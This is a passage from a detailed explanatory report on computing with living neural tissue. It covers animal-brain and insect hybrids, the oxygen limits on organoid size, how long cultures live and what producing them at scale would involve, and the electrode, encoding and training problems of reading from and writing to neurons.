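A matching equation for the right side brings the total to six parameters. Memory of this kind cut the prediction error by about a quarter, and the six-parameter model beat every model without memory, including one with 28 parameters. The memory probably was in the neurons themselves and lasted a few hundred milliseconds. Cutting the spinal cord, which might have carried signals away and back, made no difference.

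A separate experiment estimated how many variables are needed to describe the tissue's state. The researchers connected the brainstem to simulated weights that had two state variables in one test and four in another. In two of three brains, the combined systems had four and six state variables, which leaves two for the tissue in both cases. The tissue from the third brain had three. These numbers describe what a single electrode picked up, and the brainstem as a whole is certainly more complicated. But only the recorded signals affected the robot, and a few lines of code could probably have steered it about as well.

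The group also looked for learning. They cut the sensitivity of the robot's left sensors to a tenth of normal, let the robot drive for 20 minutes, and then restored the sensitivity. Afterwards the robot headed on average 10.4 degrees further to the right than before, although results varied widely. In 13 control runs with normal sensors, its direction did not change significantly.

Chao and colleagues describe this as a tendency to compensate for the imbalance, but also call the changes unpredictable. The wiring suggests that the changes prolonged the steering error rather than compensating for it. The left sensors mainly drove the right wheel, so dimming them was enough to make the robot veer right. If the brainstem had compensated, the right wheel would have sped up, and the robot would have veered left once the left sensors were working again. Instead, the neurons that had received less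 input became less responsive, so the robot kept veering right.

### Four rats and a weather forecast

Miguel Nicolelis's laboratory at Duke University linked the brains of three or four living rats at a time into what it called a "Brainet", described in *Building an organic computing device with multiple interconnected brains* (Pais-Vieira, Chiuffa and colleagues, 2015). The rats had electrodes in the area of the cortex that processes touch. The researchers stimulated one side of each rat's brain and recorded between 15 and 66 neurons per group from the other side.

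In the first task, four thirsty rats received water if the brain activity of at least three of them rose and fell together after a pulse train. They succeeded in 58% of trials, compared with 46% in sessions before the task, and improved over about a week and a half. No signals passed between the brains in this task. The rats also tended to whisk and lick after the pulses, and the researchers note that summed activity in this brain area is a good indicator of those movements. Much of the synchrony may therefore have come from the rats making the same movements in response to the same pulses.

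The other tasks used a decoder that learned which neurons best distinguished two patterns of pulses. The table gives the share of correct results. In the two tasks with several steps, a result counted as correct only if every step was correct.

| Task | Linked rats | Single rats | No stimulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell two pulse patterns apart | 74.2% | 61.3% | 54.3% |
| Pass a pattern along for four steps | 35.4% | 15.6% | 7.9% |
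| Combine two patterns by a logical rule | 45.2% | 30.3% | 22.8% |

The second and third tasks are the first task repeated. If the decoder identifies a pattern correctly 77% of the time, it will get four in a row right 35% of the time and three in a row 46% of the time. These are almost exactly the scores for the "tactile memory" and logic tasks.

In the memory task, the computer decoded the first rat's response to determine which of the two patterns it had received, then sent a fresh copy of that pattern to the second rat. It repeated this from the second rat to the third, and from the third back to the first. The blog post *so long robo rat overlord i hardly knew ye* compares this to a game of broken telephone in which an outsider listens to each whisper and passes on the original message if he can make it out. The stored memory was one bit, and the computer held it between trials.

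The weather forecast worked the same way. One rat received a pattern for rising or falling temperature, and two others received one for air pressure. The computer decoded both and applied a rule the researchers had written: if the temperature was rising and the pressure falling, rain had become more likely, and otherwise less likely. It then sent the answer to all three rats as another pattern and decoded that too. The whole chain was correct 41% of the time. Without the rats, the computer could have applied its rule directly to the weather data and made no errors.

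Four linked rats distinguished the patterns better than one, but some of the improvement comes from pooling. If four rats that are each right 61.3% of the time vote independently, and a coin toss settles ties, the group is right about 67% of the time. The decoder probably reached 74% by giving more weight to the best neurons, whichever rat they were in.

The rats' state also mattered. Accuracy fell to 60.6% under anaesthesia, and synchrony failed when awake rats received no reward. Pais-Vieira and colleagues take this as evidence that the results depended on the rats' attention and not just on an automatic response to the pulses. That seems partly right, but the anaesthetised rats, tested in only two sessions, still scored above the 54.3% recorded without stimulation, so part of the effect may have been automatic.

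In *Computing Arm Movements with a Monkey Brainet*, Ramakrishnan, Ifft and colleagues (2015) gave the linked brains a more natural task. Two or three monkeys moved a virtual arm together. In one version, one monkey controlled the arm's horizontal position and another its vertical position. A monkey's brain already plans movements, so the computer only had to decode the plans and combine them.

### Insects as sensors and vehicles

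Insects suit this approach best when the task is something they already do well. In 2020, Saha and colleagues at Washington University in St. Louis put electrodes into the first region of the locust brain that processes smell. The neurons responded differently to different explosive vapours within about half a second. A classifier using recordings from one locust was right about 60% of the time, and pooling recordings from seven locusts raised this to about 80%. The antennae detected the chemicals, the brain turned them into distinct patterns of spikes, and software learned which vapour each pattern represented. Reservoir computing divides the work in much the same way, but here the locust also supplies a chemical sensor that would be hard to build.

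An antenna can also detect odours without the rest of the insect. In 2025, a group at Shinshu University in Japan flew a drone that used a silkmoth antenna to find sources of odour up to about five metres away. The antenna turned the odour into a voltage, and a program steered the drone.

Engineers steer insects by using electronics to set the direction, while the insects control their own walking. Lin, Vuong and colleagues at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore reported in 2025 that a robotic arm could fit a cockroach with electrodes and a small electronic backpack in 68 seconds. Pulses made the insects turn or slow down, and four of them covered about 80% of a small test area with obstacles in about ten and a half minutes. Researchers at Osaka University used ultraviolet light instead of nerve stimulation. They shone it at a cockroach's eyes, and the insect instinctively turned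 away from the light.

The review *Progresses of animal robots* names short life span as the main limit on insect robots and describes attempts to steer longer-lived animals. In a goldfish, stimulation pulses to one cluster of neurons in the brain produced rhythmic swimming movements. The fish has circuits that generate the rhythm, so the pulses did not have to specify each tail beat.

*Artificial Nervous Systems* describes an experiment in which electronics, rather than living tissue, did the neural processing and a cockroach provided a muscle. An artificial nerve converted pressure on a sensor into pulses, combined them, and moved the insect's leg.

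### Human organoids in rat brains

An organoid in a dish has no blood supply and receives no sensory input. In 2022, Revah and colleagues at Stanford University provided both by transplanting human cortical organoids into newborn rats, in the part of the cortex that processes touch. The rats lacked a working immune system, so they could not reject the grafts. Rat blood vessels grew into the human tissue, which came to fill about a third of one hemisphere. The transplanted neurons grew much larger than those in organoids kept in dishes.

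When the researchers moved a rat's whiskers, some of the human neurons responded. The signal reached these neurons through the rat's own sensory pathways, so the response shows that the graft was connected to those pathways, but not that it did any useful processing.

In another test, the researchers made the human neurons sensitive to blue light and gave the rats water if they licked when the light switched those neurons on. The rats learned to lick in response over about two weeks. The human tissue influenced their behaviour only by providing a cue, which the rats connected to the water before deciding to lick.

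Xing, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Organoid Brain‐Machine‐Interface Devices for Central Nervous System Repair*, propose using organoids as a living layer between electrodes and a patient's damaged brain. The obstacles they identify include immune rejection, tumours and random connections between graft and host. A transplant therefore gives an organoid a body and a blood supply, but not the precise wiring of the region around it.

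### Pig brains after death

Vrselja and colleagues at Yale University went further with artificial life support than anyone who has used a brain to control a machine. In 2019 they reported connecting pig brains from a slaughterhouse, four hours after death, to pumps that circulated an oxygen-carrying fluid for six hours. Blood vessels responded to drugs again, the tissue consumed oxygen and sugar, and neurons in slices cut from the treated brains could still fire.

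The brains did no detectable computation. The Yale team found no coordinated electrical activity across the brain, and the fluid contained drugs that suppress neural firing, partly to protect the cells. The experiment showed that a large brain's cells can partly recover outside the body, but the team deliberately did not test whether its circuits could work again.

### The price of ready-made circuits

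Isolated brains deteriorate quickly. Perkins reports that lamprey tissue can survive for weeks in cold saline, but Henderson, in *SCIENTISTS CREATE ROBO-FISH CYBORG*, says the laboratory's record for a single brain is three days. Cortical Labs claims its cultures last up to six months. *An Overview of In Vitro Biological Neural Networks for Robot Intelligence* notes that removing a brain can also damage it and that its inner neurons remain hard to reach. It gives these problems as reasons why later researchers turned to cultures.

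A brain left in the animal gets its oxygen and nutrients from the body, but someone has to operate on each animal and look after it. The Duke rats had electrodes implanted on both sides of the brain and went without water so that they would work for it. A culture grown from a donor's skin cells requires none of this, and for many people that would be reason enough to choose the culture, even if the rats had computed something useful.

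Production is also difficult to expand. The Northwestern laboratory ordered about 200 lampreys a year, and one researcher removed the brains by hand. Cockroaches are the exception, since they breed easily and a machine can now fit the electrodes. Being able to steer these insects is useful in a collapsed building, but they can't serve as general-purpose processors.

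## How large can the tissue grow, and how long does it last?

Tissue grown in a dish has no blood supply. In a brain, capillaries run a few tens to hundreds of micrometres apart, so no cell is far from oxygen. In a dish, oxygen has to diffuse into the tissue from the surrounding liquid, and the cells near the surface use it up before it gets very far. This limits how large an organoid can grow, but it hardly matters for a flat culture, which is only a few cells thick.

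### The diffusion limit

Imagine a ball of tissue with radius R, in which every cubic millimetre uses oxygen at the same rate, Q. The liquid keeps the oxygen concentration at the surface at C. Now take any smaller sphere of radius r inside the ball. Once conditions are steady, the oxygen that diffuses in through the surface of this sphere must equal the oxygen that the cells inside it use:

4πr² × D × (slope of the concentration at r) = (4/3)πr³ × Q

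D is the diffusion constant, which measures how easily oxygen moves through tissue. The slope is therefore Qr/3D. Adding it up from the centre to the surface gives a total drop in concentration of QR²/6D. The ball is as large as it can be when this drop equals C, because no oxygen is then left at the centre:

R = √(6DC/Q)

*Roles of Diffusion Dynamics and Molecular Concentration Gradients in Cellular Differentiation* (McMurtrey, 2017) gives this as one case of the general formula √(2sDC/Q), where s is 3 for a ball, 2 for a cylinder and 1 for a flat slab.

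For tissue in ordinary culture liquid, Bonart, Srinivasula and colleagues (2026), in *Computational design of artificial supply networks for engineered human tissue*, use a D of 0.002 square millimetres per second and a C of 0.2 moles per cubic metre. For Q, *Where Is the Oxygen?* quotes a classic measurement by Kety, who found that 100 grams of human brain use about 3.5 millilitres of oxygen a minute. That is about 0.026 moles per cubic metre per second. The figure covers the whole brain, but the cortex seems to be similar. Mächler, Fomin-Thunemann and colleagues (2022), in *Baseline oxygen consumption decreases with cortical depth*, measured oxygen in the cortex of awake mice, and one of their fits comes to 0.025 in the same units. In metres, the limit is then

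R = √(6 × 2×10⁻⁹ × 0.2 / 0.026) ≈ 0.0003 m

or 0.3 millimetres. Cells die before the oxygen runs out completely. If they need at least 0.04 moles per cubic metre, the estimate in *Experimental and Computational Methods for the Study of Cerebral Organoids*, the radius shrinks to 0.27 millimetres.

Because R grows with the square root of C, saturating the liquid with pure oxygen raises C fivefold but R only 2.2-fold. Bonart and colleagues found a similar increase in a simulation with liver cells, where the largest healthy ball grew from just under 0.6 millimetres across to about 1.3.

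At 200,000 cells per cubic millimetre, a plausible density for brain tissue, a ball with a radius of 0.3 millimetres holds about 23,000 cells. In *Organoid intelligence (OI)*, the article that launched the Johns Hopkins programme, Smirnova, Caffo and colleagues (2023) set a goal of 10 million cells. At the same density, a single ball of that many cells would be 4.6 millimetres across, and the liquid around it would need to contain more than fifty times as much oxygen. Even blood carries only about thirty times as much oxygen as culture liquid. The alternative is to use about 440 of the smaller balls and find a way to connect them.

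### Why organoids outgrow the limit and die inside

Real organoids can reach 3 or 4 millimetres across, according to *Air–liquid interface–centered oxygen engineering in human brain organoids* (Vijakumaran, Anjum and colleagues, 2026). They can grow this large partly because young tissue uses less oxygen than an adult cortex. McMurtrey notes that stem cells, including neural ones, tend to get their energy by breaking down sugar without oxygen, while mature neurons depend on oxygen. *Allometric scaling in-vitro* (2016) reports that cells in three-dimensional tissue also use less oxygen than the same cells in a flat layer.

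An earlier model by McMurtrey, based on low estimates of oxygen consumption, put the limit for an evenly filled ball at about 1.4 millimetres across. With the values of D and C above, that limit corresponds to a consumption rate about a fifth of the adult brain's. *Mathematical Models of Organoid Cultures* (Montes-Olivas, Marucci and Homer, 2019) describes a version of the model in which an organoid grows largest if its most active cells are in the outer shell, where oxygen is plentiful. Real organoids are built roughly this way, with less active cells or fluid-filled cavities further in.

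The rest of the explanation is that much of a large organoid is dead. Dead cells use no oxygen, so a living rim can survive around them. On a ball several millimetres across, the rim is nearly flat, so the slab formula gives its thickness as √(2DC/Q). This is about 0.18 millimetres at the adult rate of oxygen consumption and 0.4 millimetres at a fifth of that rate. Vijakumaran and colleagues report that oxygen and nutrients reach cells only within about 0.2 to 0.4 millimetres of the surface, which is close to these estimates. In an organoid 4 millimetres across, a rim of that thickness makes up between 27% and 49% of the volume, so diameter is a poor guide to how much working tissue an organoid contains.

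A dead core also harms the tissue around it. It disrupts the support cells that organise the growing cortex and stops production of the cell types that appear late in development (Qian, 2026, *Overcoming diffusion limits to advance brain organoids*). Restoring oxygen may not repair this damage. In one experiment that Vijakumaran and colleagues describe, cells in oxygen-starved organoids began dividing again once they had normal oxygen, but the lost mature neurons did not return. Many laboratories shake or stir their organoids, which refreshes the liquid at the surface but does not improve diffusion inside them.

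### Slicing

The simplest remedy is to make the tissue thinner. Technicians cut an organoid with a vibrating blade and lay the slices on a porous membrane, with liquid below and air above. By the slab formula, a slice that receives oxygen through both faces can be about 0.35 millimetres thick if its cells consume oxygen at the adult rate. It can be thicker while its cells are immature. In practice, slices are between 0.2 and 0.5 millimetres thick.

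Qian's own slices, first reported in 2020, were half a millimetre thick. They kept producing neurons for at least 150 days and formed separate deep and upper layers of cortex, which intact organoids usually fail to do. Another group's slices grew long bundles of nerve fibres. Slicing limits only the thickness, so a disc 4 millimetres wide and half a millimetre thick would still contain about 1.3 million cells at the density used above.

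This method is laborious because Qian's slices thicken as they grow, so researchers must recut them every month. Some slices also flatten, which damages their internal structure. Researchers can avoid cutting by growing organoids that stay small and have a single internal cavity, whereas ordinary ones may have dozens. These smaller organoids suffer less from lack of oxygen and vary less between batches. But in the original study their walls were no more than 0.3 to 0.4 millimetres thick, too thin for the full set of cortical layers.

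### Pumps and channels

Researchers can also pump liquid around or through the tissue. In *Microfluidic device with brain extracellular matrix promotes structural and functional maturation* (2021), Cho and colleagues kept organoids on a chip with flowing liquid and added nanoparticles that glow more brightly when oxygen is scarce. On day 30, organoids in an ordinary plate glowed more than twice as brightly as those on the chip. Brightness measures oxygen only indirectly, so the chip did not necessarily double the oxygen, but the tissue on it was clearly better supplied. Qian adds that such organoids develop thicker cortex-like zones and more mature electrical activity than organoids in still liquid.

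Even when liquid flows around an organoid, its middle still depends on diffusion, so engineers would have to run channels through a larger piece of tissue to supply it. Bonart and colleagues simulated a grid of channels, each a tenth of a millimetre wide, running along the edges of half-millimetre cubes of tissue. Such a grid could support two to four times its own volume of tissue with ordinary culture liquid, and more than fifteen times with liquid holding as much oxygen as it can.

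Engineers could in principle repeat such cubes until the tissue was centimetres across. But the simulation used liver cells, and it showed that a blocked channel starves part of the tissue beside it. Gas bubbles often cause such blockages in small devices. Laboratories have already pumped liquid through centimetre-sized constructs that contained no neurons. In brain organoids, networks of soft channels have reduced cell death in the interior. But according to Qian, a developing cortex is sensitive to mechanical constraint, so a scaffold that feeds the tissue may also distort it.

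### Blood vessels

Ideally, the tissue would grow its own blood vessels to supply oxygen. Several groups have combined brain organoids with the cells that line blood vessels, and these cells do form tubes, but Qian judges that the tubes don't solve the oxygen problem. Many are dead ends, and none are connected to an inlet and an outlet, so no liquid flows through them. Most are also less than 5 micrometres wide. A tube's resistance to flow is inversely proportional to the fourth power of its width, so a tube half as wide needs sixteen times the pressure for the same flow.

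Vessels also grow slowly. At the average rate that Bonart and colleagues cite, 5 micrometres an hour, a new vessel would take about 17 days to reach the centre of an organoid 4 millimetres across. The cells there would suffocate long before then. Laboratories have done better with other kinds of tissue, keeping liquid flowing through living vessels around clusters of pancreatic cells for weeks. The most effective supply for brain organoids so far comes from transplanting them into an animal, whose own vessels grow into the graft.

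### Joining small organoids

If each piece has to stay small, researchers can try to connect several into a larger network. They can press two organoids together until they fuse, but this makes a thicker lump with the same oxygen problem. Nerve fibres are a better link because they are thin and can cross a gap that liquid flows through. In 2024, Osaki and colleagues at the University of Tokyo placed two human organoids at opposite ends of a narrow channel. Fibres from each grew through the channel to the other, and the pair showed more intense and complex activity than single organoids or fused ones.

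Two is still far from 440. More complex activity also isn't the same as more computing power, which would have to be tested on a task. Cortical Labs' HIVE system avoids the biological problem by linking cultures through electronics, but the cultures can exchange only what the electrodes pick up.

### Tissue that stays fetal

The oxygen limit is a major reason organoids stay immature. According to Vijakumaran and colleagues, they rarely develop beyond the equivalent of the early second trimester of pregnancy, while Qian puts the limit somewhat later, before the end of that trimester. Organoids often lack the upper layers of the cortex, which form last. They also tend to lack microglia, the brain's immune cells, and the cells that form and surround blood vessels. Shao, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Opportunities and Challenges of Brain-on-a-Chip Interfaces*, list maturation and the formation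 of distinct brain regions among the field's unsolved problems.

Some features develop further. Smirnova and colleagues report organoids in which about 40% of the nerve fibres had myelin, the fatty insulation that speeds up signals, compared with about 50% in a human brain. They acknowledge that nobody has yet shown how the myelin affects the organoids' function.

Estimates scaled down from the adult brain are less reliable because organoid tissue is immature. Smirnova and colleagues suggest that an organoid of under 100,000 cells could theoretically store 800 megabytes, because it is about one three-millionth the size of a human brain. The calculation holds only if each cell has about as many usable synapses as a cell in an adult brain, and in the same article they say it is not yet clear whether organoid cells do.

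Tissue keeps developing for months, but maturing takes up part of the time it could be used. In the Johns Hopkins organoids, neurons were present after four weeks and support cells after eight, and one type of support cell was still increasing in number at fifteen weeks. Cortical Labs' researchers first tested their flat cultures after 60 days on the chip. If the company's figure of up to six months counts from the day the cells go onto the chip, even the longest-lived cultures would be a third of the way through their lives by the first test.

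FinalSpark's organoids last about 100 days on its platform, but Smirnova and colleagues cite groups that have kept organoids alive for more than a year. The shorter lifespan is therefore more likely to come from conditions in the machines than from a built-in limit in the neurons, and better engineering might extend the tissue's working life considerably.

### Feeding, infection and variation

Living tissue needs regular care. The Daily Perspective's *Melbourne Biotech Launches Cloud Service Powered by Living Neurons* (2026), an AI-written summary of a report in The Register, quotes Cortical Labs' chief executive, Hon Weng Chong, as saying "We remove the fluid every 24 hours", because the neurons use up its oxygen and glucose. Staff also adjust the gas around the cultures to about 5% oxygen, versus 21% in air. This level suits a flat culture, but by the formula above it would halve the maximum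 radius of an organoid.

Chong hopes automation will eventually take over this work. If servicing took five minutes per machine, the 120 CL1 units in Melbourne would need ten hours of labour a day, and the 1,000 the company hopes to run in Singapore would need 83.

Each change of liquid can also let in bacteria or fungi, and a culture has no immune system to fight them. Sealed systems with automatic pumps would reduce the risk, but a contaminated supply of liquid could then infect many cultures at once. The companies' lifetime figures don't show how many cultures are lost to contamination.

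Even healthy cultures differ, and fewer than half of those in the Illinois study showed the type of activity that worked best for computing. A culture also changes from day to day, so the Pisa researchers had to retrain their decoder daily to keep it accurate.

Some of this variation has physical causes that engineers could control. Vijakumaran and colleagues attribute part of the difference between batches of organoids to uneven oxygen supply, and note that deeper liquid over the cells reduces the oxygen that reaches them. But neurons also wire themselves differently every time, so controlling the liquid will not make two cultures identical.

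### What a factory would need

A manufacturer would start with standardized cells. Cortical Labs' researchers already freeze their neurons partway through development, so one large batch can supply many chips over a long period. This removes some of the differences between donors and batches, but not those that arise after the cells settle on a chip.

The culture equipment also has to handle many pieces of tissue at once. Growing organoids in bulk is fairly easy, and FinalSpark has kept thousands in stock for a platform that holds sixteen. But Qian says many perfusion devices hold only one organoid and use custom-made plumbing. He calls for standard plates that can perfuse dozens or hundreds of organoids, which would also suit a computing company.

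Replacing cultures would be a large and permanent part of running a computing centre. Suppose each culture lives on its chip for six months, maturing for the first two and working for the other four. A centre with 1,000 working cultures would then have to bring 250 new ones into service every month and keep another 500 maturing on chips. If only 44% of cultures turned out to be good enough, as with the mouse neurons in Illinois, the centre would have to start about 570 a month and keep more than 1,100 maturing.

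Early quality tests could therefore save a lot of money, because every culture that fails at 60 days has occupied a chip for two months. Some of Smirnova's co-authors are helping to write guidance on good practice for stem-cell and organ-on-chip cultures. A computing company would also have to test how each culture responds to a standard set of pulses, and repeat the test as the culture aged. Even a replacement culture that passed would need its own calibration, and anything the old culture had learned would be lost with its cells.

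## Can information be written in, read out and copied?

When a trained culture dies, its owner has no copy to load onto a replacement. An artificial neural network is stored as numbers in a file, which a computer can read, change and copy exactly. A culture usually connects to a computer only through the electrode array underneath it, which carries very little information in either direction.

### Electrodes and neurons

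A CL1 has about 60 usable electrodes for somewhere between 200,000 and 800,000 neurons, or one for every 3,300 to 13,000.

Much denser arrays exist. *Emergence of Deviance Detection in Cortical Cultures*, a study of how cultures respond to unexpected stimuli, used an array with 26,400 electrodes on about 8 square millimetres. Schottlender and colleagues give the same area for the CL1's array, so the denser array has 440 times as many electrodes. If it held 200,000 neurons, there would be fewer than eight neurons per electrode.

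However, the system in that study could record from at most 1,024 of these electrodes at a time, and the researchers stimulated each culture at only ten sites. *A very large-scale microelectrode array for cellular-resolution electrophysiology* reported in 2017 that most large arrays capable of stimulation were limited to about three dozen sites at once. It is therefore much easier to record from many neurons than to send each of them a different signal.

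### How many bits get through

A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If each of 60 electrodes in a CL1 either delivers a pulse or does not in every fiftieth of a second, 60 × 50 = 3,000 bits could enter the device each second, or somewhat more if the pulses also vary in strength.

For the way out, suppose that each electrode detects five spikes a second and records their timing to the millisecond. The chance of a spike in any given millisecond is then p = 0.005, and that millisecond carries at most

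−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) ≈ 0.045 bits

This comes to 45 bits a second for one electrode and about 2,700 for 60. Both estimates are far too high as measures of useful communication, because neighbouring neurons tend to fire together, many spikes have nothing to do with the input, and different pulse patterns can produce responses that no decoder can tell apart.

The results of classification experiments give a better idea of how much survives the whole trip. If a task has M equally likely answers, and the system is right with probability a and spreads its errors evenly over the wrong answers, each answer carries

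log₂ M + a log₂ a + (1 − a) log₂[(1 − a)/(M − 1)] bits

The Dresden digit task had two possible answers and the system was 95.6% accurate, which gives 0.74 bits per image. It processed 1,000 images in three hours, so it transmitted about 0.07 bits a second. Kim and colleagues sent one of ten light patterns every second. Their best type of culture was about 80% accurate and therefore transmitted about 2 bits a second. The few cultures with nearly 95% accuracy transmitted almost 3.

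These rates are a thousandth or less of the theoretical limits for 60 electrodes. They are not hard limits, since neither group was trying to send information quickly and a two-answer task cannot carry more than one bit per trial. But adding answers did not help in Dresden. With four digits instead of two, accuracy with feedback fell to 50.6%, which by the same formula is only 0.22 bits per image. (The true figure would be higher if the system mostly confused particular pairs of digits.)

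### Why one pulse excites many cells

The liquid around the neurons conducts electricity in all directions, so current from an electrode spreads beyond any one cell. In a uniform conductor, the voltage around a small contact is inversely proportional to distance. Doubling the current therefore doubles the radius at which the voltage reaches a given level, and in a flat culture that radius encloses roughly four times as many cells. This is only a guide, because whether a neuron fires also depends on its shape and on how the voltage varies along it. The cells that fire then excite others through their synapses. Wang, Gordon and colleagues (2025), in *From microelectrode arrays to all-optical and multimodal neural interfaces*, count the spread of current among the main weaknesses of electrode arrays.

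Smaller electrodes can stimulate individual neurons with much less charge. In *Single-Cell Electrical Stimulation Using CMOS-Based High-Density Microelectrode Arrays*, Ronchi, Fiscella and colleagues (2019) stimulated single neurons with less than 2 picocoulombs, using electrodes of 5 by 9 micrometres and targeting the part of the cell where spikes begin. A typical CL1 pulse of 2 microamperes for 200 microseconds delivers 400 picocoulombs, more than 200 times as much.

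An experimenter can write to a single cell, but first has to find an electrode that excites only that cell. *Sub-millisecond closed-loop feedback stimulation between arbitrary sets of individual neurons* reports that a pulse from one electrode often made several neurons fire directly, even with electrodes 18 micrometres apart.

### Why a pulse interrupts recording

During a pulse, the voltage near the stimulating electrode swings by several hundred millivolts to several volts, according to *Advances in Neural Recording and Stimulation Integrated Circuits*. A swing of half a volt is ten thousand times as large as a 50-microvolt spike. It drives the output of an amplifier built to detect spikes to its maximum, where it stays until the circuit recovers. The disturbance also reaches other electrodes. *Optimal Multichannel Artifact Prediction and Removal for Neural Stimulation* puts these artefacts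 in the millivolt range, which is still enough to hide neural signals.

*A CMOS IC-based multisite measuring system for stimulation and recording* describes a circuit by Jimbo and colleagues that could record from the stimulating electrode 3 milliseconds after a pulse. By then, a neuron that the pulse excited directly has probably already spiked. At 50 pulses a second, losing 3 milliseconds after each pulse also means losing 15% of the recording time.

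The very large array reduces the artefacts with a stimulator directly beneath each electrode, which shortens the wiring that stores unwanted charge. Kim and colleagues took the simpler approach of stimulating with light and using the electrodes only for recording.

### Reaching the inside of an organoid

A flat array touches an organoid only at the bottom. If an electrode can detect spikes up to a tenth of a millimetre away, an array under a round organoid half a millimetre across, the size FinalSpark uses, could record from at most 10% of the organoid's volume. For an organoid 4 millimetres across, the maximum is 0.2%.

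The Johns Hopkins group behind organoid intelligence has proposed wrapping organoids in soft shells of electrodes, like miniature versions of the caps used to record brain waves from the scalp. On the same assumption, a complete shell would reach 78% of the smaller organoid but only 14% of the larger one. Shells could therefore reach most of the tissue in organoids small enough to survive without blood vessels, provided oxygen can get through the shell. Larger tissue would need electrodes inside it or another way to reach its interior.

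Light is one way to write information into neurons. In optogenetics, researchers add a gene that makes neurons produce light-sensitive channels, so that a flash makes those neurons fire. Wang and colleagues describe devices with arrays of tiny mirrors that project patterns of light onto a culture, and holographic methods that target cells at different depths. But tissue scatters light, and too much light damages cells, which limits how many neurons researchers can target at once. Light can also carry information out, through proteins that glow when calcium enters an active cell. These signals distinguish individual cells better than electrodes do, but they change too slowly to separate rapid spikes.

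Molokanova, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Non-genetic neuromodulation with graphene optoelectronic actuators*, made neurons respond to light without changing their genes by placing the cells against graphene, an extremely thin form of carbon. Light energizes electrons in the graphene, and these electrons displace ions beside the cell membrane, which can trigger a spike. In flat cultures, a 2-millisecond flash was enough to trigger a single spike.

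The researchers mixed graphene flakes into organoids as they formed, then aimed a narrow spot of light at one neuron at a time. This worked in about 20% of attempts, and they think the rate was low because few neurons lay against a flake. Covering the outside of an organoid with graphene raised average activity more than embedding flakes did, but the flakes produced the largest increases at individual electrodes, up to 39-fold compared with 16-fold for the covering. Weeks of regular light flashes also made organoids with embedded flakes more active and increased the expression of genes involved in synapses, so the method might help organoids mature.

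The same study connected the organoids to a four-legged robot. When the robot's sensor detected an obstacle, the system delivered a programme of flashes. If the firing rate at least doubled across half of the electrodes or more, software made the robot turn aside. The robot avoided the obstacle in all ten trials, and in none of ten trials with data from organoids without graphene. However, the trials used prerecorded activity, so no living organoid responded to the robot in real time. The organoid's response also came down to a yes or no that the robot's sensor had already provided. The demonstration is good evidence that flashes reliably excite this tissue, but the tissue did not work out where the robot should go. (The research team included staff of Nanotools Bioscience, a company that makes light sources for this method.)

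### Choosing an encoding

Even with a perfect interface, researchers have to decide which pulses represent which input. In their July 2026 preprint, Schottlender and colleagues compared four ways of encoding images. Rate encoding sends more pulses per second for brighter parts of the image. Burst encoding sends a short train of pulses, with smaller gaps for brighter parts. Latency encoding sends the pulse earlier for brighter parts, and phase encoding shifts pulses relative to a regular cycle. The decoder used either the earliest responses or the number of spikes in successive time bins.

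The table gives the accuracy of the best session for each combination, with 50% expected from guessing.

| Encoding | Decoder uses | Sessions | Before feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burst | Earliest responses | 55 | 91.9% | 95.6% |
| Rate | Spike counts | 3 | 85.9% | 62.1% |
| Rate | Earliest responses | 7 | 67.2% | 62.8% |
| Phase | Spike counts | 2 | 72.7% | 52.5% |
| Latency | Earliest responses | 1 | 67.8% | 51.0% |

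Burst encoding performed best by a wide margin, but comparing the best of 55 sessions with the best of three strongly favours the encoding with more sessions. The other encodings' poor performance with feedback is more interesting. The decoder stayed fixed while the feedback pulses acted on the culture, so the pulses may have altered the responses that the decoder relied on.

The choice of electrodes also made a large difference. Burst encoding reached 95.6% when the researchers used moderately active electrodes for the image and four electrodes for each kind of feedback. The best result was 87.6% with sixteen electrodes for each kind of feedback, and 83.3% when the layout included electrodes whose activity drifted or dominated the rest. The most accurate layout had only four sessions and the least accurate had 39, so extra attempts cannot explain the difference. But the preprint does not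 report which layout the other encodings used. If they used the least accurate one, some of burst encoding's lead is due to a better choice of electrodes.

All of this happened in one culture. In later experiments, activity became concentrated in a small part of the array, and accuracy declined despite further tuning. The best encoding for one culture and task may also be poor for another. *Biomimetic Visual Information Spatiotemporal Encoding Method for In Vitro Biological Neural Networks* (Wang, Lv and colleagues, 2025) uses a form of phase encoding to give robots controlled by cultures a sense of sight. But in Dresden, phase encoding did little better than guessing once feedback began. No theory predicts which encoding will work, so researchers have to search by trial and error, as Zhou and colleagues did with their 1,296 settings.

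### Training without access to the synapses

Engineers train most artificial networks by backpropagation, which calculates a separate correction for every weight. Consider a tiny network that multiplies its input x by one weight and then by another:

y = w₂w₁x

If the correct output is t, the error can be written as E = ½(y − t)². The rates at which it changes with each weight are

∂E/∂w₁ = (y − t)w₂x

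∂E/∂w₂ = (y − t)w₁x

Suppose x = 1, w₁ = 2, w₂ = 0.5 and t = 2. The output is 1, which is too low, and the two rates are −0.5 and −2. The program moves each weight by a tenth of its rate in the opposite direction, to 2.05 and 0.7. The output rises to 1.435.

The correction for w₁ depends on w₂, so the program has to know the weights further along the path to calculate it. It then has to set w₁ to its new value. Nobody can do either with the synapses of a culture. The conceptual preprint *Biological-Hybrid Intelligence* (Barros, López Bernal and Scherer, 2026) notes that living tissue has no directly accessible counterpart to this kind of training. If each of 200,000 neurons has 1,000 synapses, there are 200 million connection strengths to adjust, and feedback that only distinguishes success from failure provides at most one bit per trial for all of them. Dopamine added to the nutrient liquid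 is no more specific, since it reaches every cell.

Brains may have a better method, in which individual neurons receive their own feedback. MIT's McGovern Institute reports that Mark Harnett's team found evidence of this in mice trained to control particular neurons through a brain–computer interface. If brains do learn this way, they need connections that deliver the right signal to each cell. A randomly wired culture probably lacks these connections, so its neurons may be missing part of what they would normally use to learn.

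Some researchers try to guide the cells' own plasticity. Shao, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Repetitive training enhances the pattern recognition capability of cultured neural networks*, repeatedly applied patterns of stimulation and found that the network's structure changed and recognition became more accurate. Yaron and colleagues describe an experiment by Tessadori and colleagues, who delivered strong trains of pulses after a virtual robot's successful movements. Hippocampal neurons in separate compartments steered the robot better than randomly connected ones. In both experiments, the researchers chose the pulses but could not control which synapses changed.

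Online supervised learning avoids the problem by correcting only weights that are stored in a computer. The Tohoku researchers used a version called FORCE to make rat cultures generate signals. At each step, the decoder produces an output y = Wx from the recorded activity x. The program compares it with the target f and changes the weights:

W(new) = W − (y − f)(Px)ᵀ

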